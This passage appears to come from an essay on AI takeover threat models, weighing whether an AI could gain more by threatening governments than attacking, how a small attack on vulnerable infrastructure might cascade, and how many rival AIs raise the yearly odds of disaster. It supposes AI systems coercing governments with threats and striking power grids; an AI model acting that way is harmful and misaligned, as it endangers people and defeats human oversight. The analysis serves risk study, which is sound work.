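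An AI might gain more from a threat than from an attack. Carlsmith notes that, unlike a human enemy, an AI would not fall ill from a biological weapon and might have backups in many places. It might also have no known location for a government to strike, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that helps deter nuclear attacks. But the world's infrastructure is built for humans, and people may not believe a threat if carrying it out would destroy the AI's own power supply. Making demands also reveals that the AI exists, and governments that give in once have to expect more demands.

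Threatening or attacking a small part of a system could still do very wide damage. Sienicki and Sienicki note that, in a sufficiently vulnerable system, a single action could start failures that continue without further action from the AI. But they insist that anyone who claims this should explain what starts the failures, how they spread and why the safeguards don't stop them. An argument that humans would go extinct must also show why no one would survive, since people live in many different places and conditions, and some could probably adapt even to a global disaster. The low cost of doing serious damage is therefore good evidence that a poor AI could be very dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it could kill everyone.

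Having many rival AIs helps prevent any one of them from dominating, but it could also make destruction more likely. If 1,000 AIs each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will do so that year. The other 999 may be able to defend against it, but they would have to act before the damage was done. They may have only minutes to react to an attack on a power grid, compared with years if an AI tries to buy up the world.
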